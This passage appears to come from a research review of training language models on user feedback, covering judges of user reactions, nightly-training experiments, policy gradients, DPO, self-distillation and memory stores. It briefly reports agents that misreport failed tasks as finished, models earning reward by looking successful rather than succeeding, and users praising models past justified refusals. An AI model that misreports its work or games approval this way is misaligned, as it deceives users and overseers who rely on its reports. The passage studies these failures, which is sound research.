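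To find the reason, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with good-or-bad labels computed by a rule from three known attributes of each image: photorealism, visual appeal and chaos. Reward models trained on those three attributes now did better than one trained on the label alone. Adding other attributes made little difference, and training only on the wrong attributes made the predictions much worse.

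AI models had supplied all the attribute labels, so poor labels may account for part of the first result. The second result still matters for the design of feedback forms. If a form covers tone, length and clarity, but the user was unhappy about a wrong date, the detailed answers can be less useful than a thumbs-down. Specific questions can also take as long to answer as general ones. Annotators needed 56.1 seconds to decide which of two images was more distorted and 52.7 seconds to say which they preferred overall. Free marking avoids the problem of choosing the right questions, because users decide what to mark.

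### Reactions that reward bad behaviour

Even clear feedback can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused, and sometimes using praise to coax it into going further.

Users also complain when a model is right to refuse. Peng and colleagues turned WildChat follow-ups into WildFB, a dataset of about 186,000 responses labelled by the user's apparent satisfaction. They then used a language model to find complaints about justified refusals and correct the labels, which changed 572 of them, about 0.3% of the total. In test cases where refusing was right, the correction raised the accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter reward model from 28.5% to 90.4%. On harmless requests, however, its accuracy in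 favouring the helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, so neither version was clearly better. Users can cause this problem without hostile intent, and the checks before release must also deal with deliberate poisoning.

The judge also makes errors in reading user reactions, which add to these biases. In their 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested an automatic extractor on 101 pieces of feedback they had found by hand. It reported 134 pieces, of which 58 were correct and 76 were invented or misplaced, and it missed 43 of those found by hand. They still used it to collect examples that users had praised, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 8,400 of these beat its untrained version in 78% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. But a model trained on the same number of random chats won 75%, so most of the gain came from training on chats in general and very little from the feedback.

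That was a single round of training, so the extractor's mistakes had no chance to compound.

### Five judges over two weeks and a year

Kongsilp tested what happens when training repeats every night. The learner was Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, working as a shopping assistant. Training updated only a rank-8 LoRA adapter. The model's 30 daily tasks came from WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted and on recent older lessons. Kongsilp calls one such run a life and ran 127 lives across five experiments, most with five lives per judge.

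The model regularly took an exam of 50 held-out tasks, scored from 0 to 100. It scored about 13 before learning anything. The table gives the results of the first experiment.

| Judge | How it decided what became a lesson | Mean score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | A fixed rule applied to the user's verdict, with no reading errors | 41.6 |
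| Self | The model's review of its own attempt | 27.0 |
| Self, hearing the user | The same review, with the user's words included | 23.1 |
| No judge | No learning | 14.2 |

The top row shows the best achievable result, using a judge that no deployed system has. When the model judged itself, it learned almost as fast at first, averaging 55 after a week without the user's words and 45 with them. In the second week, scores fell in every one of these lives. Learning from the stated verdict was slow because clear praise was rare. It produced at most seven lessons per life in two weeks, none of them a failed attempt. Results varied widely, with three lives ending at 54 to 61 and the other two barely changing.

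Kongsilp then ran a year-long test of the self-judge that receives user feedback. Its five runs peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back near their starting level by day 14, and averaged 5 at the end, with three at zero. A single run judged by the true outcome reached 64 by day 14 and finished the year at 61.

To test whether the adapter was overwriting what it had learned, Kongsilp tried the same self-judge with four adapter designs: the original, one whose learning rate halved every four days, a new adapter every two days with the old ones frozen, and a series of new adapters of shrinking rank. All four averaged between 46 and 53 after one week and between 26 and 38 after two, so protecting old weights did not stop the decline.

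This makes the judge the more likely cause, and between 17% and 47% of the lessons the self-judges accepted did come from failed attempts. But with every judge except the true outcome, the model also got a second try at tasks it had failed and trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts, so some of the decline may come from that extra training.

### A separate judge that reads the user

Kongsilp's alternative was a second 0.6B model with its own adapter, frozen throughout each life so that it could not deteriorate along with the learner. It received the user's request, the type of move the user made next, and the user's words, but nothing about what the assistant had done. It answered 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part wrong), 0 (wrong) or null (unclear). Attempts scored 100 or 80 became lessons, usually at half weight for an 80, while the learner learned nothing from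 a null.

Version 1 learned from about 40,000 WildFB reactions with their existing labels, plus some silent or noncommittal ones. It interacted with a simulated user who either said nothing or described the outcome plainly. On day 14, it averaged 39.7 across its lives, compared with 16.1 for the self-judge that receives the user's replies. With only five lives each, the difference was not statistically significant.

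Version 2 learned from the labels of a much larger model, which also wrote difficult examples such as sarcasm and polite disappointment. Kongsilp tested it with a more realistic user, who sometimes gave up politely, answered vaguely or moved on without comment. Three of five lives collapsed after the first night. In one typical case, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the assistant bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. Version 2 scored this reaction 100, with a confidence of 0.92, and the assistant trained on its own failure. One to three such lessons were enough to ruin each of the three lives. In a variant that waited for five new lessons before training, two of five lives still ended near zero.

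Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, grudging acceptance and silence don't count as clear verdicts. On reactions recorded in the previous experiment, version 3 misclassified as successes 1.0% of the reactions in which users complained politely or gave up, down from 15.8% with version 2. However, it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

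Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, not far below the 63 reached with the true outcome. The fifth had collapsed after learning on the first night from one user who politely gave up. The other four then declined to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. Still only 2% to 10% of their lessons came from failures, but they received about two lessons a day, a tenth of what the true-outcome judge supplied. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, though version 1's lives had held their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would help settle the question, but Kongsilp has not yet run that test.

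The danger of the first night follows from simple arithmetic. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. The share of failures among the lessons is then

(1 − s)f / [(1 − s)f + sa].

With a = 0.12 and f = 0.01, close to version 3's figures, about 5% of the model's lessons come from failed attempts when it succeeds 60% of the time. When it succeeds only 15% of the time, as a beginner might, that share rises to 32%, even though the judge is just as accurate. A beginner also has few lessons, so one bad example can make up most of a night's training. Of the 20 lives with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

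Among the 97 two-week lives that learned at least once, those with a higher share of failed lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first-night comparison is more convincing because all the lives started from about the same level.

### When the user cannot see the result

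WebShop's simulated user always knew what the assistant had bought. In Kongsilp's last experiment, on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the customer saw only the conversation, but success depended on changes to a hidden database of bookings and orders. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent failed, but the customer thanked it and confirmed that this was all they had needed. Version 3 classified the thanks correctly and gave them a score of 100.

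About 80% of the lessons that version 3 accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Over 30 days, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on these lessons went from completing 23% of the exam tasks to completing 4%. Interpreting the customers' words better would not have prevented this, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed.

Agents may even learn to exploit such ignorance. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows mathematically that a model can earn more reward by looking successful than by succeeding when people can only partly observe the outcomes they judge and training ignores this. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for a user, some failed tasks seemed finished because the agent misreported the result. In one group of cases, misreporting was associated with higher user satisfaction.

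The 1.7B customer-service agent also got worse, even with accurate lessons. With the true outcome as judge, its overall score fell from 23% to 13%. With three lives per judge, the gap between 13% and 4% was not statistically significant. Keeping only successes can fill the training data with tasks the model already does well. About three quarters of the agent's correct lessons came from airline tasks, which were easier for it. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%.

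It is uncertain how far these results extend to the assistants people use. The models had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger model might judge its own work better. All the users were simulated. Version 3's success on the WebShop user is not an independent test, because Kongsilp designed that user, built version 3 after seeing version 2 fail, and gave it a labelling guide with an example almost identical to the thank-you that caused the failure. The skill was also narrow. Before training, the assistant bought something in only 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks with the true outcome as judge, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. It had mostly learned to press "Buy Now", while the assistants that collapsed had mostly learned not to press it. A subtler skill might be slower to learn and harder to undo with one bad lesson.

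### A procedure for the judge

The experiments support asking three questions in a fixed order, and learning nothing from a reaction that fails either of the first two.

1. **Could the user see the outcome?** The user who wrote "I said YES or NO only" could see that the answer was too long. A customer can't see whether an airline's database has changed, and a programmer who accepts code without running it doesn't know whether it works. In such cases the system should check the result directly, or wait for a later sign such as a failed test, a returned item or a second call about the same booking.
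2. **Is the reaction a verdict on the result?** "That's exactly the size I wanted" is one. "Thanks for trying", a new request and silence are not, and neither is praise that a user offers to coax the model past a refusal. A complaint about a refusal needs a separate check of whether the refusal was justified.
3. **How good was the result, and how sure is the judge?** If the judge's confidence is below a threshold, it should abstain. Because beginners fail more often, the threshold should be strictest in the first days, when a developer can also afford to check every accepted lesson by hand.

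Later, checking a random sample of successes and failures is enough to estimate a and f, and the formula above then gives the expected share of bad lessons. Strictness has a drawback, as version 3's fading lives suggest, so Kongsilp recommends adding verified outcomes wherever they exist and balancing the replayed lessons across skills. For the shopping assistant, a purchase the customer keeps takes longer to confirm than a thank-you, but it isn't affected by politeness.

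## Turning a reaction into an update

Once the judge has accepted a lesson, the system has to work out how to change the weights. When a programmer accepts or rejects a code suggestion, the system gets one number for the whole output. A message such as "I said YES or NO only" can also show which words were wrong, but it is harder to convert into a gradient.

### Learning from one number

Let R(x, y) be the reward for giving response y in context x, such as 1 if the user accepts it and 0 otherwise. The model's average reward in that context is

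J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y),

summed over every possible response. Users react only to the response they see, so the system can't compute this sum. Calculus offers a way round the problem. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)].

This is the policy gradient. The right-hand side is an average over responses the model produces, so the system can estimate it from ordinary use. For each response, the system computes ∇log π(y | x), the direction to move the weights to make that response more likely, and multiplies it by the reward. A positive reward therefore makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

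The choice of rewards also determines when a model should stay silent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Suppose that an accepted suggestion earns a, a rejected one earns −b, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

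ap − b(1 − p) = (a + b)p − b,

which is positive exactly when p > b/(a + b). With a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, the threshold is 25%. Doubling both numbers would leave the threshold at 25% and double the size of each step. Without a penalty for rejection, the threshold would be zero, and the model would learn to show anything that had the slightest chance of acceptance.

This doesn't require a separate predictor of p. If the model shows a suggestion with probability q, its expected reward is q(p − 0.25), which rises with q if p is 40% and falls if p is 10%. Training therefore moves q in the right direction even though the model never outputs an estimate of p. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

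### Why the data must be fresh

The policy gradient formula holds only for on-policy data, meaning responses from the same version of the model that the system is updating. Suppose the current model offers a short suggestion half the time and a long one the other half, and users accept 60% of the short suggestions and 40% of the long ones. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, accepted short suggestions make up 30% of the on-policy data and accepted long ones 20%, so the update favours the short suggestion.

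Now suppose the data come from last week's version, which showed the long suggestion 80% of the time. Accepted long suggestions make up 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of these data, and accepted short ones make up 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The same update would push the model towards the long suggestion, even though users accept it less often when they see it.

A system can correct for this by weighting each example by the current probability of the response divided by its probability when the user saw it. The weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the short suggestion and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the long one, which restores the shares of 30% and 20%. The system must have recorded the old probabilities, though, and if the old and current models differ greatly, a few examples with very large weights can dominate the update. Cursor instead collects new data after each update. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a checkpoint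 and gathering the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours. On-policy training also tends to cause less forgetting.

### Scores from conversations

Conversations rarely include an accept button, so the system has to infer the score from what people write. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, using a game played by paid workers. A worker saw ten abstract silhouettes, three to five of them marked as targets, and described the targets over several turns. The model, IDEFICS2-8B, saw the same shapes in a different order and had to select the targets. It had first trained on 25 games between people.

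After each round of games, the original IDEFICS2-8B read what the worker wrote after each selection and labelled the reaction. It had no information about which shapes were the targets. In one version of the experiment, positive reactions gave a reward of 1, neutral ones 0 and negative ones −0.1.

Negative rewards can make this kind of training unstable. Since ∇log π equals ∇π/π, the gradient can grow very large as a response becomes less likely, so each update that lowers the response's probability can make the next update larger. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each negative example by the response's current probability divided by its probability when it was generated. This factor shrinks as the response becomes less likely, so the updates shrink toward zero.

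The method that worked best discarded negative reactions and trained the model to imitate the selections that had drawn positive ones. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. When Chen and colleagues brought back the original model in the final round, it succeeded in 33% of games, so the gain did not come from workers getting better at describing shapes. They suggest that negative reactions helped little because there were so many possible selections that ruling one out barely narrowed the choice.

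This method trained on all the data so far, including selections by older versions. That is reasonable when an approved selection is correct, but in the earlier example, where users sometimes accept both suggestions, the method would reproduce the old version's habits.

The study is unusually strong evidence because its users were real people, who played 7,230 games over four weeks across all the methods. The task also suited the method. Workers could see every selection, and over 90% of the reactions that the model labelled positive were positive or neutral. Progress stalled in the fourth and fifth rounds. A model with a more expressive LoRA adapter kept improving in a side experiment, so limited capacity may have been one cause. Chen and colleagues warn that their models specialised in this one game and probably lost some of their other abilities.

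### More attempts from one reaction

An agent can learn from a low score that its attempt was poor, but not what a better one would be. Even after a good score, it has not tested other approaches. Tan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from one attempt per task gave an online gain of 5.63 points on AI research tasks but a loss of 0.44 points on office tasks.

Their solution saves a copy of the workspace before each task. After the user has commented on the result, the agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies, when the server has time to spare. The original, frozen model turns the user's feedback into a checklist and scores each attempt three times, and the system keeps the median. It then computes an advantage for each attempt,

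A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and uses this in place of the reward. If the frozen model is equally generous to all seven attempts, the generosity cancels out. Tan and colleagues leave the user's own score out of the group because the model tends to score more generously than the user. Mixing the two could make the attempt that the user saw look worse than it was.

This raised the online gain to 10.66 points on research tasks and 4.54 on office tasks. The analysis also shows when extra attempts are worthwhile. Suppose that no score is off by more than ε, apart from leniency shared by the whole group. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt is then guaranteed to beat a single attempt on average if the best attempt in the group is better than a single one by more than 2ε. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this guarantee requires the best of seven to be better by more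 than 0.1. The method also needs a workspace that the system can restore, so it suits editing a spreadsheet better than negotiating with a customer.

### Turning complaints into preference pairs

When a user explains what was wrong, a model can try to write a better answer. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise its answers using the user's next message. The revision became the preferred answer y⁺ and the original became the rejected answer y⁻. The training loss, from a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), is

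−log σ(β{log[π(y⁺ | x, u)/π₀(y⁺ | x, u)] − log[π(y⁻ | x, u)/π₀(y⁻ | x, u)]}).

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, u is a written profile of the user based on earlier conversations, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how steeply the loss changes with the difference. The loss falls as the new model makes the revision more likely, relative to the original, than it was under the frozen copy.

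Many requests receive no useful follow-up. For these, Jin and colleagues sampled 64 answers, scored them with a reward model that could see the user's profile, and trained on the best and worst.

An AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, considering the user's history. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons. Training on revisions raised this to 52.0%, or 54.9% when the model also saw the profile while answering. In a separate study, ten people compared the trained models with the untrained Llama. The model trained on revisions won 72.6% of the time, and the one trained with profile-based rewards won 74.0%.

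However, most of the gain did not depend on what users had said. A model trained on new answers written without the complaint or the original answer won 46.3% of the comparisons with ChatGPT, so using them added fewer than six points of the 19.5-point improvement. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the model trained with profile-based rewards scored 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for one trained without profiles.

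Filtering mattered far more. Jin and colleagues discarded low-quality examples, including revisions that the reward model scored below the original. Without these filters, the gain on the user-based evaluation shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. This may be partly due to how they built the dataset. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's writing, they replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's but kept the users' messages, so many complaints were about answers that no longer appeared in the data.

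Another experiment used math problems and simulated users who pointed out the faulty step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Training on pairs generally worked better than imitating the revisions alone. This differs from Chen and colleagues' finding that rejected actions didn't help, possibly because each rejected answer here came with a better version. Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset, so their results don't show how the method behaves when each update changes the next day's feedback.

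### Using the model's own hindsight

A full rewrite takes time to generate and can change parts of the answer that the user liked. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by running the original answer through the model a second time. They add the user's next message o to the prompt x, describe it as a future message, and tell the model to use it as guidance. The model then recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer without generating new text. These new probabilities form the hindsight policy, π(· | x, o).

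The score for token i, called its advantage, is

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎),

where y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the model begins an email with "Hey", and the user then asks for a formal tone. If "Hey" originally had a probability of 0.6 and has only 0.05 in hindsight, its advantage is ln(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5. Training will make "Hey" less likely when the user next needs a work email. A token whose probability stays the same gets a score of zero, so the complaint about tone needn't affect the correct date in the second paragraph.

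These scores can replace the reward in the policy gradient. To see why, take one position in the answer, and write π(v) for the original probability of token v and h(v) for its probability in hindsight. Training treats h as fixed. The divergence between the two policies is

KL(π‖h) = Σ π(v) log[π(v)/h(v)] = −E[A].

Its gradient is

∇KL = Σ ∇π(v) log[π(v)/h(v)] + Σ ∇π(v) = −E[A ∇log π].

The second sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. Moving the model towards its hindsight policy is therefore the same, on average, as a policy gradient step with the advantage as the reward. The system can compute this step over every token in the vocabulary or only the token the model wrote. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose the simpler single-token version, which is right on average but noisier. They call the method self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) because the model learns from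 its own better-informed predictions.

The method itself also filters out irrelevant messages. When the user followed an email request with "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero. However, the model sometimes treated a change of subject as mildly positive, so a user who gives up and moves on could slightly reinforce a bad answer.

### Does hindsight follow what users want?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also link the advantage to a hidden reward, r, which measures what the user values. They make two assumptions. First, users choose their next message with probability proportional to p(o | x) exp[r(x, y, o)]. Second, the hindsight policy follows Bayes' rule exactly, so that π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) p(o | x, y). The advantage of a whole response, averaged over the messages that the user might send, is then

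r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where r(x, y) is the average reward over those messages and Z makes their probabilities add up to 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are idealised. Z also weakens the conclusion, because it depends on the response. If a response left the user equally happy whatever message came next, Z would cancel the reward exactly, and the response would score zero no matter how happy the user was. The argument makes the method more plausible, but evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

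In the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat that shows signs of feedback. They then repeated the training with 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval (obeying instructions) | Hard prompts (maths and coding) | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
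| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| After WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| After unfiltered WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| After WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

With filtered data, the larger model improved on every test. With unfiltered data, most of its gains shrank and its score on hard prompts fell. The smaller model improved most on AlpacaEval but also got worse on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to use follow-ups from users. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that feedback is useful only if the message is informative and the model can interpret it.

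GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these conversations, so the data were off-policy. The researchers did not have those models' token probabilities, so they could not apply the correction described earlier, and the gradient remained biased. The gains did not come from copying stronger answers. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the same answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

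They also tested whether the method could adapt a model to one person. A simulated user wanted short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, or about three updates at 16 interactions each, the adapted Qwen3-4B's summaries beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons. After 200 interactions, they won over 95%. In another test, the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted.

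Qwen3-8B then learned three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones. The preferences, which included avoiding emojis and cutting filler praise, were compatible with each other.

The simulated users were told to comment only on their own preferences, and the same model played the users and judged the results. These experiments show that a model can learn quickly from clear and consistent feedback, which real users rarely provide.

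### Why self-distillation can become unstable

Researchers call the hindsight policy the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. Here they are the same model with different prompts, so updating the student can also change the teacher. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that this can create a feedback loop in which the student learns to sound more confident, which makes the teacher more confident too. Even when the teacher was updated more slowly than the student, answers became shorter and reasoning got worse than with a fixed teacher.

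A fixed teacher's signal, however, fades as the student catches up. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) proves that when teacher and student share weights, this kind of training cannot simultaneously be stable, keep improving the student, and avoid leaking the teacher's extra information. In a chat product, leakage could mean the model refers to a complaint the current user never made.

Length can also distort training. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that because advantages add up over tokens, a student can improve its training score by changing the length of its answers without reasoning better. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies hindsight to agents, using the observed consequence of an action instead of a user's message. It divides the loss by the length of the action.

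Another common remedy, according to *OGLS-SD* (2026), is to combine self-distillation with reinforcement learning from an overall score.

### OpenClaw-RL

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two in a system that trains while people use it. They tested it on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The user's device, the server that answers requests, the judge and the trainer work independently, so users never have to wait for training. Each new request from the device includes the user's reaction to the previous reply. The server can answer straight away while the judge interprets the reaction. After every 16 samples, the trainer updates the weights and passes them to the server. The test system used four GPUs for training, two for answering and two for judging.

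The judge can produce two signals from each reaction. The evaluative signal is a score of +1, −1 or 0 for the whole reply. The directive signal is a hint of one to three sentences about what the reply should have done, which the judge writes only if the reaction contains useful guidance. For example, "thanks, looks good" yields a score but no hint. When there is a hint, the system computes the hindsight policy by adding it to the prompt, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues add the user's message itself.

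The judge's instructions conflict with some of the evidence on user reactions. The judge must count thanks and moving on as signs of success, although such courtesies ruined several of Kongsilp's simulated assistants. It must also count every request for a change as a failure, so a user who asks for a vegan version of a good pasta recipe would make the model less likely to give anyone the original.

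For each token position i, the loss is the sum of two parts,

Lᵢ = w₁Lᵢ(score) + w₂Lᵢ(hint),

and Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1. The scores are available more often, while the hints carry more detail.

To keep hints from destabilising training, the judge writes three candidate hints and the system selects one. For each position in the reply, the system compares the student's four most likely tokens with and without the hint. It chooses the hint for which the two sets share the most tokens over the whole reply. A hint that steers the model towards words it would otherwise rarely produce is likely to be vague or off target.

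The system also limits, or clips, each advantage to the range from −C to C. With C = 1, the advantage of −2.5 for "Hey" becomes −1. The system then multiplies the clipped advantage by the student's probability for the token, rescaled so that the probabilities of the student's top four tokens add up to 1. If those four account for nearly all the probability, "Hey" ends up with about −0.6. A further limit reduces the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the user saw the reply, which matters because the data are always slightly out of date.

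In an experiment with tool-using agents, replies without clipping kept getting longer until half of them hit the length limit, compared with a fifth with clipping.

Wang and colleagues simulated a student who wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. These simulated users didn't state their preferences in the first message of a session. The researchers counted the model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, as adapted to a user once its first reply met that user's preferences in three sessions in a row.

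| Method | Average sessions to adapt, users trained jointly | Average sessions to adapt, each user trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |

On average, the combined method was clearly faster than the memory system when the three users shared a model, and about equally fast when each had a separate model. But results varied widely between users. With separate training, the student's model took 19.2 sessions, compared with 13.4 for Mem0, while the teaching assistant's took 11.8, compared with 16.0.

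Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared model learns faster because the three users' goals reinforce one another. A simpler explanation is that it trains on all three users' data at once, so it receives more updates by each user's tenth session. A system for one person lacks this advantage, and a memory store is then just as fast without any training, though its notes take up room in the model's input.

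In other tests, the number of sessions depended heavily on how hints were chosen and how many tokens were used. With the larger Qwen3-32B, choosing hints at random took 16.1 sessions, no better than the 15.8 for scores alone, while choosing them by overlap took 12.5. In the main system, using only the token the model wrote took 31.0 sessions, compared with 10.3 for the top four tokens. The single-token version may be right on average, but its extra noise slows learning when each user supplies so few examples. All these users were simulated, and their preferences were so simple that the test could check one preference by counting tokens.

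### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on accepted and rejected suggestions (Jackson and colleagues) | Many reactions and frequent releases | Old data can push the model the wrong way. |
| Imitating approved actions (Chen and colleagues) | Reactions that reliably indicate success | The model can copy its old habits and learns nothing from failures. |
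| Extra attempts at each task (Tan and colleagues) | A workspace that the system can restore, and spare computing power | The model may misjudge its own attempts. |
| Preference pairs from revised answers (Jin and colleagues) | New answers and a good reward model | Without filtering, most of the gain disappears. |
| Self-distillation (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | One extra pass through the model, and a model that understands the feedback | Vague feedback adds noise, and a changing teacher can amplify errors. |
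| Scores and hints together (Wang and colleagues) | A judge that can score replies and write hints | Poor hints and extreme advantages destabilise training. |

Li and colleagues compared several of these approaches on MemoryBench, using the same feedback. With Qwen3-8B, the untrained model averaged 49.17. Training it to imitate improved answers gave 48.63, DPO gave 47.81 and self-distillation gave 49.56. With Ministral3-14B, all three methods scored below the untrained model's 49.81, including self-distillation at 48.69. Almost all the feedback in this benchmark is usable, so unclear comments can't explain the poor results.

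Li and colleagues think these methods go wrong by treating each message as a single lesson. Their method, SLIFT, first splits a message into parts and compares each part with the original request. A "Fix" is something every good answer to the request must have. "I said YES or NO only" is a Fix, because the user had already asked for one word. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as making the pasta vegan. Anything else, such as an unrelated question, is "Null", and the system doesn't learn from it.

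One adapter learns the Fixes through self-distillation with a frozen teacher. An extra KL penalty keeps the adapted model close to the original where the Fix doesn't require a change. A second adapter learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the first adapter's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement.

SLIFT scored 55.85 with Qwen3-8B and 53.22 with Ministral3-14B. With Ministral, training the first adapter on both Fixes and Specs gave 51.05, slightly worse than the 51.42 from ignoring the Specs. In WildFB's real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the parts as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Null. If this classification is roughly right, only about a fifth of what users say in their follow-ups should change how the model answers everyone.

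## Keeping lessons in a memory store or in adapters

Some feedback, such as a user's request for vegan recipes, is worth keeping but shouldn't change how the model answers everyone. A system can keep such a lesson in either a memory store or an adapter, without changing the model's main weights. A memory store holds the lesson as text and adds it to the model's input when it seems relevant. An adapter holds it as a small set of extra weights.

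### How a memory store works

A system with a memory store writes a note after an interaction, curates its notes by merging duplicates and removing bad or outdated ones, retrieves those that seem relevant to a new request, and applies them by adding them to the model's input. After the complaint "I said YES or NO only", the note might be "When this user asks for YES or NO, answer with that word alone." The system could retrieve the same note by mistake for a question about mushrooms, and the model would then have to recognise that the note doesn't apply.

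*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) added an early memory store to GPT-3. In one example, a user asked what word was similar to "good", and GPT-3 answered "wood", which sounds similar. The user explained that "similar to" meant similar in meaning, and the system saved the explanation under the original question. When a later question resembled the saved one, the system added the explanation to the prompt. A gate could leave out explanations that didn't fit the new question.

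GPT-3 also output its interpretation of each question, so a user could correct it without knowing the right answer. On four tasks involving word relations, scrambled words and moral judgements, accuracy rose as corrections from simulated users accumulated. The method assumes that a model makes similar mistakes on similar questions, which is reasonable for a misunderstood phrase but less so for a wrong date.

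*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to infer why a user edited a draft, since many users don't explain their changes. If a user turns a summary into bullet points, the system saves "bullet points" together with a numerical representation of the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar saved ones, combines their preferences into one description and adds that to the prompt. Because the system selects preferences by similarity, one inferred from an email to a friend is unlikely to be used for an email to a manager.

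If the user barely changes a draft, the system saves the preference it used to write that draft. It doesn't ask the model to explain such a small edit, because the explanation would wrongly suggest that the user had no preference. But with this shortcut, as with counting edits, a draft that the user abandoned is treated as approved.

Gao and colleagues tested the method over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The simulated user's preferences included bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful stories for news articles, and the system wasn't told which source a document came from. Their method required less editing than the alternatives they tested. But the test suited the method well because the preference depended only on the type of document. A real preference may depend on something outside the text, such as who will read the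 summary.

They also left the weights alone partly for safety. Developers test a model extensively before release, and fine-tuning it for each user could invalidate the results. Notes can also make a model behave badly, but the user can read and correct the notes.

### Learning bank procedures from feedback

In Tablan and colleagues' banking experiment, described earlier, the memory store began empty. After each conversation, the agent received feedback and wrote a rule of the form "WHEN this situation occurs, THEN take this action". If the feedback showed only that the agent had failed, it could record what to avoid but could not guess at the right action. If the feedback included the correct actions, a program rejected any rule that did not contain the crucial details word for word. The agent could not save notes during a conversation, which kept unverified ideas out of the store.

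The memory system, Spark, then filtered out malicious or low-value notes, merged duplicates and resolved conflicts. In later conversations, the agent decided when to search the store. It was instructed to follow any verified rule it found or explain why the rule didn't apply.

Each figure below is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Even the agents without memory could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents.

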